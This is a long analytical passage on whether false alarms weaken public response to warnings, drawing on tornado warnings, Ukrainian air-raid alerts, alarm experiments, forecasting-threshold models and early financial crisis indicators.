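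Nothing erupted for more than five weeks, until a fissure opened a few kilometres to the north on 18 December. Residents could return just before Christmas, but on 14 January 2024 the authorities evacuated the town again, hours before a new eruption in which lava destroyed three houses. Magma moved again on 2 March, prompting another evacuation, but did not erupt. The next eruption came two weeks later, and hundreds of people had to leave the nearby Blue Lagoon spa at short notice.

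Under Ardid and colleagues' 48-hour rule, the alarm of 10 November would count as false because the eruption came 38 days later, but few people in Iceland would call it that. Magma had cracked the ground under the town, and the authorities continued to treat an eruption as possible for as long as the magma stayed there. They could do so partly because Grindavík is small and Iceland is rich. In February 2024 parliament passed a law under which the state offered to buy residents' homes, so most families no longer had to move out and back with each new alarm.

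## Tornado warnings and air-raid sirens: does crying wolf dull the response?

Families in Grindavík faced several alarms within a few months, but one small town is too little evidence to show whether false alarms make people less willing to leave. Testing this requires thousands of warnings, a record of which ones came true and some measure of what people did. American tornado warnings come closest to providing all three.

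The National Weather Service issued about 3,500 tornado warnings a year between 1996 and 2004, each lasting 41 minutes on average, according to Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*. The warnings reach people through television, phones and outdoor sirens, and the advice is to take shelter at once. About three in four are false alarms, meaning nobody confirmed a tornado in the warned area while the warning was in force. The false alarm ratio differs widely between regions, so researchers can compare places with many false alarms to places with fewer.

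### Deaths and the local false alarm ratio

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 caused more casualties in areas with higher false alarm ratios. They used a regression to hold other factors constant, including the tornado's strength, how often the area has tornadoes and how far ahead the warning came. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Each range covers several ways of defining the local ratio, over larger or smaller areas and longer or shorter periods.

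These are large effects if they come entirely from people ignoring warnings. Suppose that sheltering removes 80% of the risk of death and that half of the population shelters. For deaths to rise by 12%, the share who shelter would have to fall from 50% to 41%. For a rise of 29%, it would have to fall to 28%. In practice the fall would have to be even larger, because forecasters gave advance warning of only about half of the tornadoes in those years, and people could have ignored warnings only for that half.

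Places with more false alarms could also have more deaths for reasons other than people ignoring warnings. Cho and Kurdzo found in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* that forecasters detect more tornadoes and give fewer false alarms where radar coverage is better. People in poorly covered areas may therefore get worse warnings of real tornadoes as well as more false alarms. In thinly populated areas, a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm if nobody sees the tornado, and these areas may also have weaker houses and more distant hospitals.

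The regression controls for some of these differences, but probably not all. In their 2010 chapter, which covers the same years, Sutter and Simmons found that warnings up to 15 minutes ahead were associated with 19–51% fewer deaths than no warning, while warnings 16 to 20 minutes ahead were associated with 57% more. This is probably because the most dangerous storms are also the easiest to see coming, and the usual rating of a tornado's strength does not fully capture how dangerous it is. The extra minutes might lead some people to drive away or leave shelter too soon, but that could hardly make a warning so much worse than none. If differences between storms explain the lead-time result, they might also explain the false alarm result.

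Deaths are also a weak basis for comparing regions. Only 347 of the almost 21,000 tornadoes in the chapter killed anyone, and 41 of those caused half of the deaths, so the comparison depends heavily on where a few dozen violent storms struck. Injuries are a better basis because nearly 2,000 tornadoes caused some. The similar result for injuries makes it less likely that the link is a coincidence, but does not rule out the other explanations.

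### Asking people what they did

Surveys can measure sheltering directly. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each. They asked what people had done, how common they thought false alarms were in their area, and what they thought the term meant.

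| What respondents meant by a false alarm | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then did not happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning without good cause, whether a mistake or a lie | 35.2% |
| Did not know | 8.5% |
| A malfunction or a test of the sirens | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no reason given | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

Most respondents thought false alarms were rare. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% chose 1 or 2, although in most of their counties more than half of the warnings had been false. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict what its residents believed, but people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were less common.

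The actual false-alarm ratio did predict behaviour. When it was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct statistical evidence linking false alarms to protective behaviour, but urged caution in interpreting it.

The survey provides much less evidence about the false-alarm ratio than 804 interviews would suggest, because everyone in a county has the same ratio and the survey therefore compares only 17 places. The events ranged from false alarms to tornadoes near the top of the scale, but the regression did not control for storm severity. The ratio was also averaged over three years that included the year of the event, so a false alarm would have slightly raised the county's ratio, and people may not have taken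 shelter that day simply because the weather looked less threatening.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found the opposite in a larger sample. They surveyed about 4,000 people online in 12 south-eastern states in 2016 and matched them to the warnings in their counties over the previous five years. On average, 87–88% of the warnings had been false, but respondents put the figure at 39%. The correlation between the actual and perceived percentages was about 0.01. Neither the actual percentage nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action.

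The null result is probably not due to the survey being too small to find an effect. The published odds ratios and significance levels imply that a false-alarm ratio ten points higher went with odds of acting between 6% lower and 15% higher. The 18% reduction in the earlier survey lies well outside that range. Some of the county ratios were unreliable because the average county had only about 13 warnings in five years, and this would hide part of any real effect. But even doubling the estimates to allow for this gives a reduction of 12% at most.

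The two surveys make different comparisons, which may explain some of the disagreement. Lim and colleagues controlled for state, so they mostly compared counties within the same state. Trainor and colleagues, like Simmons and Sutter, compared counties from Minnesota to Mississippi, which differ in many ways besides their false alarms. The effect appears in the comparisons most open to confounding, which is a reason to suspect that part of it is not real.

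The findings on beliefs about false alarms are also confusing. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, people were slightly more likely to have acted if they thought false alarms were more common, and also if they thought warnings were more accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more, including more false alarms, and also take shelter more often. A survey by Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017), which Lim and colleagues cite, found instead that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

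*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. The study asked people what they would do in a hypothetical case, which may differ from what they do when a siren sounds. If misses also reduce trust, a forecaster who raises the warning threshold to protect her credibility may lose as much trust from extra misses as she gains from fewer false alarms.

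### What a false alarm looks like from home

People may know the local false-alarm ratio poorly because a tornado touches so little of the area warned. A tornado that leaves a track five miles long and 100 yards wide in a county of 600 square miles touches about one part in 2,000 of the county. If the warning covers the whole county, as warnings did until 2007, nearly everyone who hears it sees no tornado, whether forecasters later record a hit or a false alarm. A resident would have great difficulty telling a county where 60% of warnings are false from one where 80% are.

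Near misses also make the record of false alarms less clear. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if the tornado touches down just outside the warned area or just after the warning expires. Someone who sees wrecked houses in the next town on the news probably won't consider that warning false. Others may call a warning false because the tornado missed their street.

A near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. In hurricane experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, people who heard that a house had come through earlier storms undamaged became less willing to protect themselves. They became more willing when the description made clear that the house had escaped by luck, although the Weather Service would score the two cases identically.

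Whether people understand why a warning was wrong might matter for the same reason, though data from Trainor and colleagues offer little support for this idea. When the sky turns green and the storm weakens a few miles away, people can see why the forecaster worried. They have no such clue when a siren sounds on a calm evening, and the researchers note that the Weather Service had no routine way of telling the public that a warning had been false, or why. In the study, however, people who considered false alarms unjustified were no less likely to take protective action than people who considered them reasonable.

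The public can usually see why a hurricane warning proved false, because television follows the storm for days. In 1996, officials told many people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha in July and again for Hurricane Fran in September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents afterwards and found that the earlier false alarm played little part in whether people left for Fran. Evacuating disrupts a household far more than half an hour in a basement, so a cry-wolf effect might be expected to appear in evacuations if anywhere. But the study covered only one earlier false alarm, and Bertha's landfall in the neighbouring state was good evidence that the danger had been real.

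Simmons and Sutter could be right about deaths even if most people don't keep track of false alarms, provided the effect is concentrated among the people most likely to die. Mobile homes made up 7.6% of American housing in 2000 but accounted for 43% of tornado deaths between 1985 and 2007. A mobile home offers little protection, so its residents have to go somewhere else, perhaps at night and in heavy rain. Their cost-loss ratio is higher than that of someone with a basement, and a modest loss of confidence in warnings could keep them at home. Such an effect would be hard to see in a survey of the whole population.

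Lim and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 mobile-home residents and found little sign that they were unusually tired of warnings. They were as likely as other people to report taking action, and thought false alarms slightly less common. They were also less likely to say that a false alarm would make them second-guess the next warning. People may, however, describe themselves as more careful than they are.

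The tornado evidence is compatible with a small cry-wolf effect but doesn't establish a large one. An increase in deaths near the bottom of Simmons and Sutter's range is plausible. An increase at the top of the range would require such a large drop in sheltering that surveys with thousands of respondents should have detected it.

### What the Weather Service gave up for fewer false alarms

When the Weather Service installed Doppler radar in the 1990s, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60% and the false alarm ratio fell from 79% to 76%. Misses and false alarms could fall together because forecasters were better able to tell which storms would produce tornadoes. Sutter and Simmons estimate that the new radars reduced expected deaths by 45%.

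In 2012, by contrast, forecasters began issuing shorter warnings and apparently put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Brooks and Correia (2018) show in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that the false alarm ratio fell, but so did detection and lead time. Raising the warning threshold has these effects when the evidence stays the same. The table averages their annual figures for the four years before 2012 and the last four years of their record.

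| Tornadoes that had | 2008–2011 | 2013–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| A warning before they formed | 66% | 51% |
| A warning only once they were on the ground | 9% | 13% |
| No warning | 25% | 37% |

For tornadoes with an advance warning, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016. The share of all tornadoes that had an advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to half in 2016, the last year of the record.

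If the false alarm ratio fell from 75% to 70%, which is plausible, the Weather Service avoided roughly five false alarms for each additional tornado that occurred without advance warning. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed tornado.

Sutter and Simmons estimate that the time Americans spent under tornado warnings cost $3.02 billion a year in 2007 dollars, or about $860,000 per warning and just under $9 per person warned. The annual cost is almost two-thirds of their estimate of the total cost of tornadoes, and nearly six times the value they place on the deaths and injuries. Warnings would have to save about 400 lives a year to justify that cost, and they may well do so. At the death rate of the 1920s, before the Weather Service issued tornado warnings, the country would now have about 960 tornado deaths a year instead of 59, though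 better houses and medical care presumably explain part of the improvement.

The $3 billion cost estimate is too high because it assumes that everyone in a warned county loses the full 41 minutes, when many people carry on with what they were doing. Since October 2007, warnings have also followed the expected path of the storm instead of county boundaries, so they cover far fewer people. But the estimate shows that false alarms can be expensive even if they don't affect how people respond to later warnings.

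The additional misses probably did little harm by comparison. Most of the lost advance warnings were for tornadoes in the two weakest categories, which seldom kill anyone. Sutter and Simmons estimate that the strongest tornadoes cause about 27,000 times as many deaths as the weakest. The higher threshold may therefore have been reasonable because it saved people's time, but it is harder to defend as a way of saving lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other.

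The main risk of the new policy is that forecasters do not know beforehand which tornadoes will be weak. The policy works well only if they keep recognizing the violent ones, and the record contains too few violent tornadoes to measure a small decline in how often forecasters recognize them.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Someone in a country under missile attack may hear more warnings in a month than an American hears tornado warnings in ten years. Most are not followed by a strike nearby. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied 3,256 air-raid alerts between mid-March and the end of September 2022. They combined the alerts with anonymous location data from about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of those in Ukraine, to measure what people did without asking them.

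For each alert, they measured how far phones moved each minute, from ten minutes before it to 30 minutes after. Movement was steady before the alert and jumped immediately afterwards, so people were almost certainly responding to it. In March and April, phones also moved downwards, which suggests people were going to basements and underground shelters.

The response stayed strong through June, then fell sharply, and between July and September the downward movement had practically disappeared. The researchers estimate that the response to alerts prevented 1,617 civilian casualties over the whole period compared with no movement, and 1,269 compared with people moving only as much as they did in the last three months. If casualties prevented are proportional to movement, a response as weak as that of the last three months would have prevented only 348 over the whole period. By this rough measure,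 it was about a fifth as strong as the average response over the study.

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's response to the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35–45% of those observed. That is 26–31% of the casualties there would have been without the response, which is still a large benefit from a phone app and sirens. They also estimate that 8–15% of the observed casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

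The casualty figures are less certain than the movement data because they depend on a correlation, measured early in the war, between more movement after an alert and fewer casualties during it. That correlation may partly reflect other differences between the alerts, such as the kind of weapon or how close the fighting was.

### Fatigue or a lower estimate of the risk

Van Dijcke and colleagues attribute the decline to "alert fatigue", which strictly means that people respond less even though they believe the danger is as great as before. But a person who stays in bed because she has learned that the danger is smaller is applying the cost-loss rule correctly. Suppose she begins the war expecting one alert in 50 to bring a strike close to her home, and is about as confident as if she had already counted one such strike in 50 alerts. After 100 alerts without a strike nearby, her estimate should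 fall to one in 150. If sheltering was only just worthwhile at one in 50, she should stop.

The researchers tried to rule out this kind of learning by comparing places where a larger or smaller share of recent alerts had been false. If people were adjusting to the quality of the warnings, the response should have fallen less where the alerts were more accurate, but it fell about equally in both.

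This test is weaker than it looks because an alert can be accurate for a region but give an individual very little information about their own risk. The study's percentages imply about 3,600 recorded casualties, only slightly more than one per alert, and an alert could cover hundreds of thousands of people. Even where the alerts were relatively accurate, most residents had months of experience suggesting that any one alert was unlikely to harm them, so they could have learned the same lesson as residents of areas with less accurate alerts.

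The decline was steepest among people who had spent the most time under alerts in the previous three weeks. Fatigue would explain this, but so would learning, since those people may also have had more chances to see that nothing happened. Sheltering also gets harder to keep up with repetition. Ten nights in a row in a basement can make it impossible to work, so a person may stop going down even if she isn't numb to the sirens and is as convinced of the danger as before.

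The best evidence that people were still paying attention to alerts comes from the days around events such as Victory Day and Independence Day, when the government issued nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence about Russian plans. The response to local alerts on those days was about 50% greater than to similar alerts at other times. Van Dijcke and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warnings made the risk more salient. The result is also consistent with people having learned to save their effort for the alerts that mattered most.

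People nearer the front line also responded more strongly, with the response halving about every 275 km. The researchers again attribute this to salience, arguing that the chance of a bombing should not vary much within one alert region. That is doubtful near the front, where only some towns are within artillery range.

The mix of people who heard the alerts may also have changed. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS*, a study of evacuation messages, reports a strong response to the first message and weaker responses to later ones, as we would expect if the people willing to leave had already gone. In Ukraine, millions of people, presumably among the most frightened, fled their homes in the first months of the war. Those who stayed may have been less inclined to run for shelter from the start.

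The researchers ruled out some other explanations, including that people had switched to sheltering in an inner room at home, because the response fell just as much among people who were away from home or already travelling. The fall in compliance is real, but the study does not show how much of it was a mistake. More persuasive messages, which Van Dijcke and colleagues recommend, would be the remedy for fatigue, but if people have correctly judged that most alerts don't concern them, it would be better to warn fewer people at a time.

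Israel's Home Front Command divides the country into well over a thousand alert zones, so that a rocket aimed at one town need not send the whole district to shelters. Warning times range from about 15 seconds near Gaza to about 90 in Tel Aviv, which leaves no time to look for confirmation. Israel's defences make it hard for residents to judge how reliable the sirens are, because when an interceptor destroys a rocket, the siren was justified but no strike follows. Someone who stays in bed through many such sirens may conclude that sheltering is unnecessary. Interceptors do lower the risk, but they do not stop every rocket.

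A weaker reaction to sirens is not always harmful. When Iraq first fired missiles at Israel, on 18 January 1991, Israelis went into sealed rooms and put on gas masks because they feared a chemical attack. Kark, Goldman and Epstein (1995) counted 147 deaths from all causes in Israel that day, when about 93 would have been normal. The missiles killed almost nobody, so fear and the strain of the precautions probably caused the extra deaths. The attacks continued for several weeks, but the jump in deaths did not recur.

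## Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms, and the threshold they imply

The Ukrainian data could not show how much of the fall in sheltering came from fatigue and how much from learning that the risk was small. In a laboratory, researchers can set how often an alarm is right and the penalty for ignoring it, then observe how people respond as the errors add up.

### Shocks that never came

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a long series of such experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told people they would soon receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Judging by measures such as heart rate, they were less afraid the second time. Breznitz called this the false alarm effect.

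In some experiments, subjects could also protect themselves. Three warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock, and subjects had three minutes to act. Most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began. False alarms affected protective behaviour as well as fear, and Breznitz tried to separate the two effects by changing how long subjects had to decide.

A slower heartbeat doesn't prove that someone has stopped believing a threat. In an earlier experiment by Hess and Breznitz, 96 people waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also had a stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. This group relaxed when the task ended, and their heart rates then showed less fear than the other group's, although both groups were equally certain to be shocked.

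The false alarm effect could also be ordinary learning. Suppose a woman arrives 90% sure that a threatened shock will come. If she holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier threats, one cancellation should lower it to 82%, but if she holds it as if it came from only one, it should fall to 45%. People who have just met an experimenter are probably closer to the second case, while people in Oklahoma who have heard tornado sirens for 20 years are closer to the first. A single false alarm may therefore matter much more in a laboratory than in Oklahoma.

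### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

James Bliss, whose doctoral dissertation was *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), studied how people respond to persistently unreliable alarms. In 1995 he, Richard Gilson and John Deaton reported that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so if half were true, they answered about half. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it also appears when people try to guess which of two lights will come on next.

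Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they are true, is usually a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, answering one costs $10 and ignoring a true one costs $100. Answering every alarm costs $10 per alarm, and answering none costs $25 per alarm on average. Answering a random quarter costs about $21, more than twice as much as answering them all. Matching makes more sense if people have some idea which alarms to ignore.

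An alarm system also affects people while it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with an alarm from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when no alarm sounds. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. If Bar-Joseph is right about 1973, Elazar's reliance was misplaced, because the collection system he trusted was switched off.

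A lower threshold should therefore make people slower to answer alarms but free them from keeping watch. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested this on student pilots. In place of flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while they watched a small display for aircraft on course to pass within three miles. An alert helped them, but it was wrong for 20 of the 80 aircraft in each 14-minute run. These errors were 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other.

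The pilots complied less with the alarms when more of them were false, as expected, but they flew better and judged the conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted that a slower response might improve accuracy, because a conflict is easier to judge when the aircraft is closer. They concluded that designers have good reason to accept extra false alarms.

This conclusion may not extend to rare events. More than half of the aircraft in the experiments were on a collision course, so going from one false alarm per miss to four raised the false alarm ratio only from 22% to 28%. The ratio for tornado warnings is about 75%.

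People can also trust a bad alarm for too long. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may keep using an alarm that is right less than about 75% of the time, even though they would do better without it.

### Alarms at work

Air traffic control offers a test of the cry-wolf effect among professionals, because computers warn controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five American facilities. They looked for a change of course after each alert and measured how long it took.

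Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there came too close together no more often than elsewhere. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent".

The controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the aircraft on their own screens. This makes false alerts less harmful, but it also makes the study a weaker test of trust in alarms, because a controller who has already turned an aircraft away doesn't need to believe the alert. The study also covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a small effect.

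Counting unanswered alerts would be a misleading way to measure the cry-wolf effect, in which people neglect true alerts, because the count would include alerts that needed no action. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the length of alerts and the timing of responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres were a nuisance.

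The alarm systems with the highest share of false alarms are the hardest to study. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace, of which 313 out of 315 were false. A cry-wolf effect seems most likely there, but responses to two true alerts are too few to measure it.

Hospitals call a similar problem alarm fatigue. Most alarms from bedside monitors need no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when there had been many such alarms in the previous two hours. The nurses may have trusted the alarms less, but they may also have been busier when the monitors went off often.

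### Advice and probabilities

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, turned the cost-loss rule into a game. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens, worth ten cents. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the others. The chance of a loss changed every round but averaged 50%. Within each cost group, students saw either the exact probability, a recommendation to pay or take the risk, both, or neither. Each of the eight treatments had 30 students.

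Without a forecast, the best choice is to pay every time if protection costs 25 and never to pay if it costs 75. A forecast is useful when it makes the opposite choice better. Bolton and Katok call this opposite choice the "siren" action. The treatments with a cost of 75 resemble disaster warnings, because people normally do nothing and the siren action is to pay for protection. The table shows how often students took the siren action when it was the better choice.

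| Forecast | Protection costs 75, siren says pay | Protection costs 25, siren says take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 28% |
| Recommendation only | 62% | 68% |
| Probability only | 88% | 94% |
| Both | 82% | 91% |

Recommendations worked slightly better when the forecast supported what students would have done anyway. They followed it 86–87% of the time, compared with 78–81% when they were given only a probability.

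Bolton and Katok attribute much of the gap in the table to a cry-wolf effect. Each earlier wrong forecast made students less likely to take the next siren action, and the effect was larger when they had only recommendations. Their estimates imply that five more wrong forecasts would lower compliance from 88% to about 85% with probabilities, and from 62% to about 50% with recommendations alone.

The likely reason is that a recommendation doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. A student told that the chance of a loss is 80% knows that no loss will occur one time in five, while one who reads "take the cost" as a promise of a loss has more reason to distrust the source when nothing happens. The instructions did say that the advice would pay best on average and would sometimes be wrong, but this evidently helped less than giving the probability in every round. In a second study, explaining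 how the advice was calculated reduced the cry-wolf effect a little but did not significantly increase compliance.

The experiment is better than the Ukrainian data at separating mistakes from learning. Chance alone decided which students saw more failures. Students who were shown the exact probabilities had no reason to change their behaviour after bad luck, yet they changed it somewhat. But students also got better at the game with practice, and on average compliance with sirens did not fall significantly over the 100 rounds.

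Bolton and Katok also measured something broader than the usual cry-wolf effect. They count a forecast as a false alarm whenever the action it pointed to turned out to be wrong, which includes an all-clear followed by a loss. If the probabilities were evenly spread, about 31 forecasts in 100 would fail in this sense. About 28 of those 31 would be misses at a cost of 75, and about 28 would be true false alarms at a cost of 25. At the lower cost, however, the siren is a signal to go without protection, so a run of false alarms made those students more likely to pay for protection they didn't need.

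The experiment therefore shows that errors of either kind make people act more as they would without a forecast. This agrees with what Ripberger and colleagues found about missed tornadoes, and is another reason to doubt that a forecaster can protect her credibility by raising her threshold.

### A threshold that allows for disbelief

Roulston and Smith worked out what a forecaster should do if a higher threshold does make people more willing to act. Let p_w be the probability above which she warns, c the cost-loss ratio and q the compliance rate. They assume that

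q = p_w^λ

where λ (lambda) measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone always complies. If λ is 1, half of the people comply when the threshold is 50%, and a tenth when it is 10%. A higher λ makes compliance fall faster as the threshold comes down.

The simplest case has forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The event then happens half of the time, so the average loss without warnings is ½, counting a full loss as 1. The forecaster warns in a share 1 − p_w of periods, and a share q of people pay c each time. The events that come with a warning make up (1 − p_w²)/2 of all periods, and those who comply avoid the loss. The expected cost is therefore

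J = ½ + qc(1 − p_w) − q(1 − p_w²)/2

If q does not depend on p_w, the lowest cost comes at p_w = c, which is the ordinary cost-loss rule. Now let λ be 1, so that q = p_w. The slope of J is then

c(1 − 2p_w) − ½ + (3/2)p_w²

The cost is lowest where this slope is zero. When protection is so cheap that c is close to 0, that happens when p_w² = 1/3, so the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. The ordinary rule would put it near zero. Roulston and Smith note that the British Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and suggest that imperfect compliance might justify that threshold.

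The 58% figure depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that compliance disappears as the threshold approaches zero. Under probability matching, people would instead comply as often as warnings come true. If forecast probabilities are evenly spread, that is still half of the time when the forecaster warns every day. The second assumption is that the event happens half of the time, which is more often than any disaster. For rare events, Roulston and Smith use an exponential distribution, in which high probabilities are much less common than low ones. The table applies their formulas to almost free protection and adds probability matching.

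| How people respond | Event half of the time: best threshold | Loss prevented | Event 5% of the time: best threshold | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | Close to 0 | Nearly all | Close to 0 | Nearly all |
| Probability matching | 33% | 59% | 5% | 7% |
| λ = 1 | 58% | 38% | 8% | 4% |
| λ = 3 | 77% | 19% | 19% | Under 0.1% |

For an event that happens 5% of the time, the best threshold with λ = 1 is 8%, which is well above zero but far below 58%.

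Raising the threshold also helps little when events are rare and people are intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith find that this cuts the expected cost by less than 5%. Suppose the event happens 5% of the time, λ is 1 and the cost-loss ratio is 1%. Raising the threshold from 1% to its best value of about 8% reduces the expected cost by only 3%, because more than nine in ten people still ignore the warnings. If everyone complied with warnings at the 1% threshold, the expected cost would be 82% lower than with no warnings.

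The largest gains come when events are common and people are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and λ of about 0.2, a threshold near 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half. Roulston and Smith calculate that, for extreme weather, a threshold as high as the Met Office's 60% implies a λ that may exceed 3. At that level the choice of threshold hardly matters, which weakens the defence of 60%.

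These results depend on an assumed formula for compliance. Roulston and Smith say that the relationship between compliance and the threshold is poorly understood, and that one person's decision may depend on what the neighbours do. Their model also keeps λ the same whatever protection costs, although people presumably tolerate more false alarms when protection is cheap. The model is most useful for showing that a forecaster of rare disasters should look for other ways to raise compliance before raising the threshold.

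### Trust that changes, and people who reason about the authority

Roulston and Smith's villagers have a fixed level of intolerance, but in *Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) trust changes with every flood and every warning. It rises by 0.1 after a hit, falls after a false alarm or a miss, and stays the same when no warning is issued and none was needed. The fall is 0.1 in most of the simulations and 0.8 in some. Preparedness is the average of trust and the community's memory of past floods, which fades by 2.8% a year. A warning reduces the damage by 80% at full preparedness and by 55% at half.

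In one simulation, a series of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduces trust in warnings, so a severe flood in year 452 does more damage than it otherwise would have, despite a correct warning. Sawada and colleagues find that forecasters should therefore keep the threshold fairly high even if protection costs nothing. The choice of threshold matters most behind high levees, where floods are too rare for people to remember them well or for forecasters to have many chances to regain trust.

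Sawada and colleagues admit that their account of trust "is not fully supported by empirical data". They have no evidence for the size of the steps or for giving trust and memory equal weight. The steps also lead to an implausible result for tornadoes. If three in four warnings are false, ten warnings lower trust by about 0.5, so even complete trust would be gone after 20 warnings. Americans have heard far more than that, and many still take shelter. Their model also requires the public to notice each false alarm, but people in Lim and colleagues' tornado surveys apparently did not.

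*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) assumes instead that people reason perfectly and have no memory. An authority receives a signal about a threat and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee doesn't see the signal, but knows how accurate it is, how likely a threat was beforehand, and what the authority stands to gain or lose. She uses Bayes' rule to infer from the order how likely the threat is.

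The cry-wolf effect in this game comes from a conflict of interest. If the authority would like people to leave even when the signal shows no threat, because it bears less of the burden of leaving, it will sometimes order an evacuation without good evidence. The evacuee knows this, so she obeys only some of the orders, even if there has been no earlier false alarm.

The paper's numerical example of this does not work. It gives a threat a probability of 0.05%, values the harm at $1.5 million and puts the evacuee's cost of leaving at $200. Leaving avoids 99% of the harm, so its expected benefit is about $742 even before an order arrives. An order can only raise the probability of a threat, so she should always obey. If leaving cost her $1,000 instead, the effect would appear with a signal that is right 80% of the time. The authority would order an evacuation in 68% of cases, and she would obey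 23% of the orders.

With a signal that is right 90% of the time, the authority would order an evacuation only when the signal showed a threat, and people would always obey. Yet because threats are rare, more than 99% of those orders would be false alarms. Perfectly rational people would tolerate nearly any number of false alarms from an authority whose reasons they understood and shared.

Rigos and colleagues offer no evidence that evacuees know the detector's accuracy or share the authority's estimate of the danger. Bolton and Katok's students also reacted to bad luck even when they knew the exact probabilities, which perfectly rational players would not do. In Sawada and colleagues' model, better forecasts make it more important to adjust the threshold to how errors affect the public's trust. But Rigos and colleagues conclude from theirs that a good enough detector removes the cry-wolf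 effect altogether. They also recommend announcing drills in advance, so that people do not mistake them for failed warnings.

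## Early warning indicators for financial crises

The models of compliance take the authority's evidence as given, but economists who want to warn of a financial crisis must first work out what counts as evidence. They have only a few dozen well-documented crises to learn from. That is still far more cases than anyone had for La Soufrière, and enough to calculate how often a proposed warning would have been right. Having this record has also led economists to argue openly about how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid missing a crisis.

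### The signals method

The collapse of the Mexican peso in December 1994 prompted much of the work on early warning indicators. In a currency crisis, a currency suddenly loses much of its value, or the central bank uses up much of its foreign reserves defending it. Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998) proposed the signals method in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They combined monthly changes in the exchange rate and reserves into one index, and counted a crisis whenever the index rose more than three standard deviations above its average.

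The method takes one indicator at a time, such as the growth of exports over the past year. The researchers choose a percentile as the threshold, for example the worst 10% of months in each country's own history, and every month in that range counts as a signal. The percentile is the same for all countries, but it corresponds to a different value in each. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a Federal Reserve study, gives the values for a 10% threshold on foreign reserves. A yearly loss of 9% is a signal in Thailand, but the loss has to reach 22% in Korea and almost 50% in Mexico.

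The researchers sort the months into the usual four outcomes, with a signal counting as a hit if a crisis begins within 24 months. They then calculate

noise-to-signal ratio = false alarm rate / hit rate

They try a range of percentiles and keep the one with the lowest ratio. A perfect indicator scores 0. A score of 1 means signals are as common in quiet times as before a crisis, so the indicator is useless. The ratio is the inverse of a signal's likelihood ratio, so a score of 0.2 means a likelihood ratio of 5.

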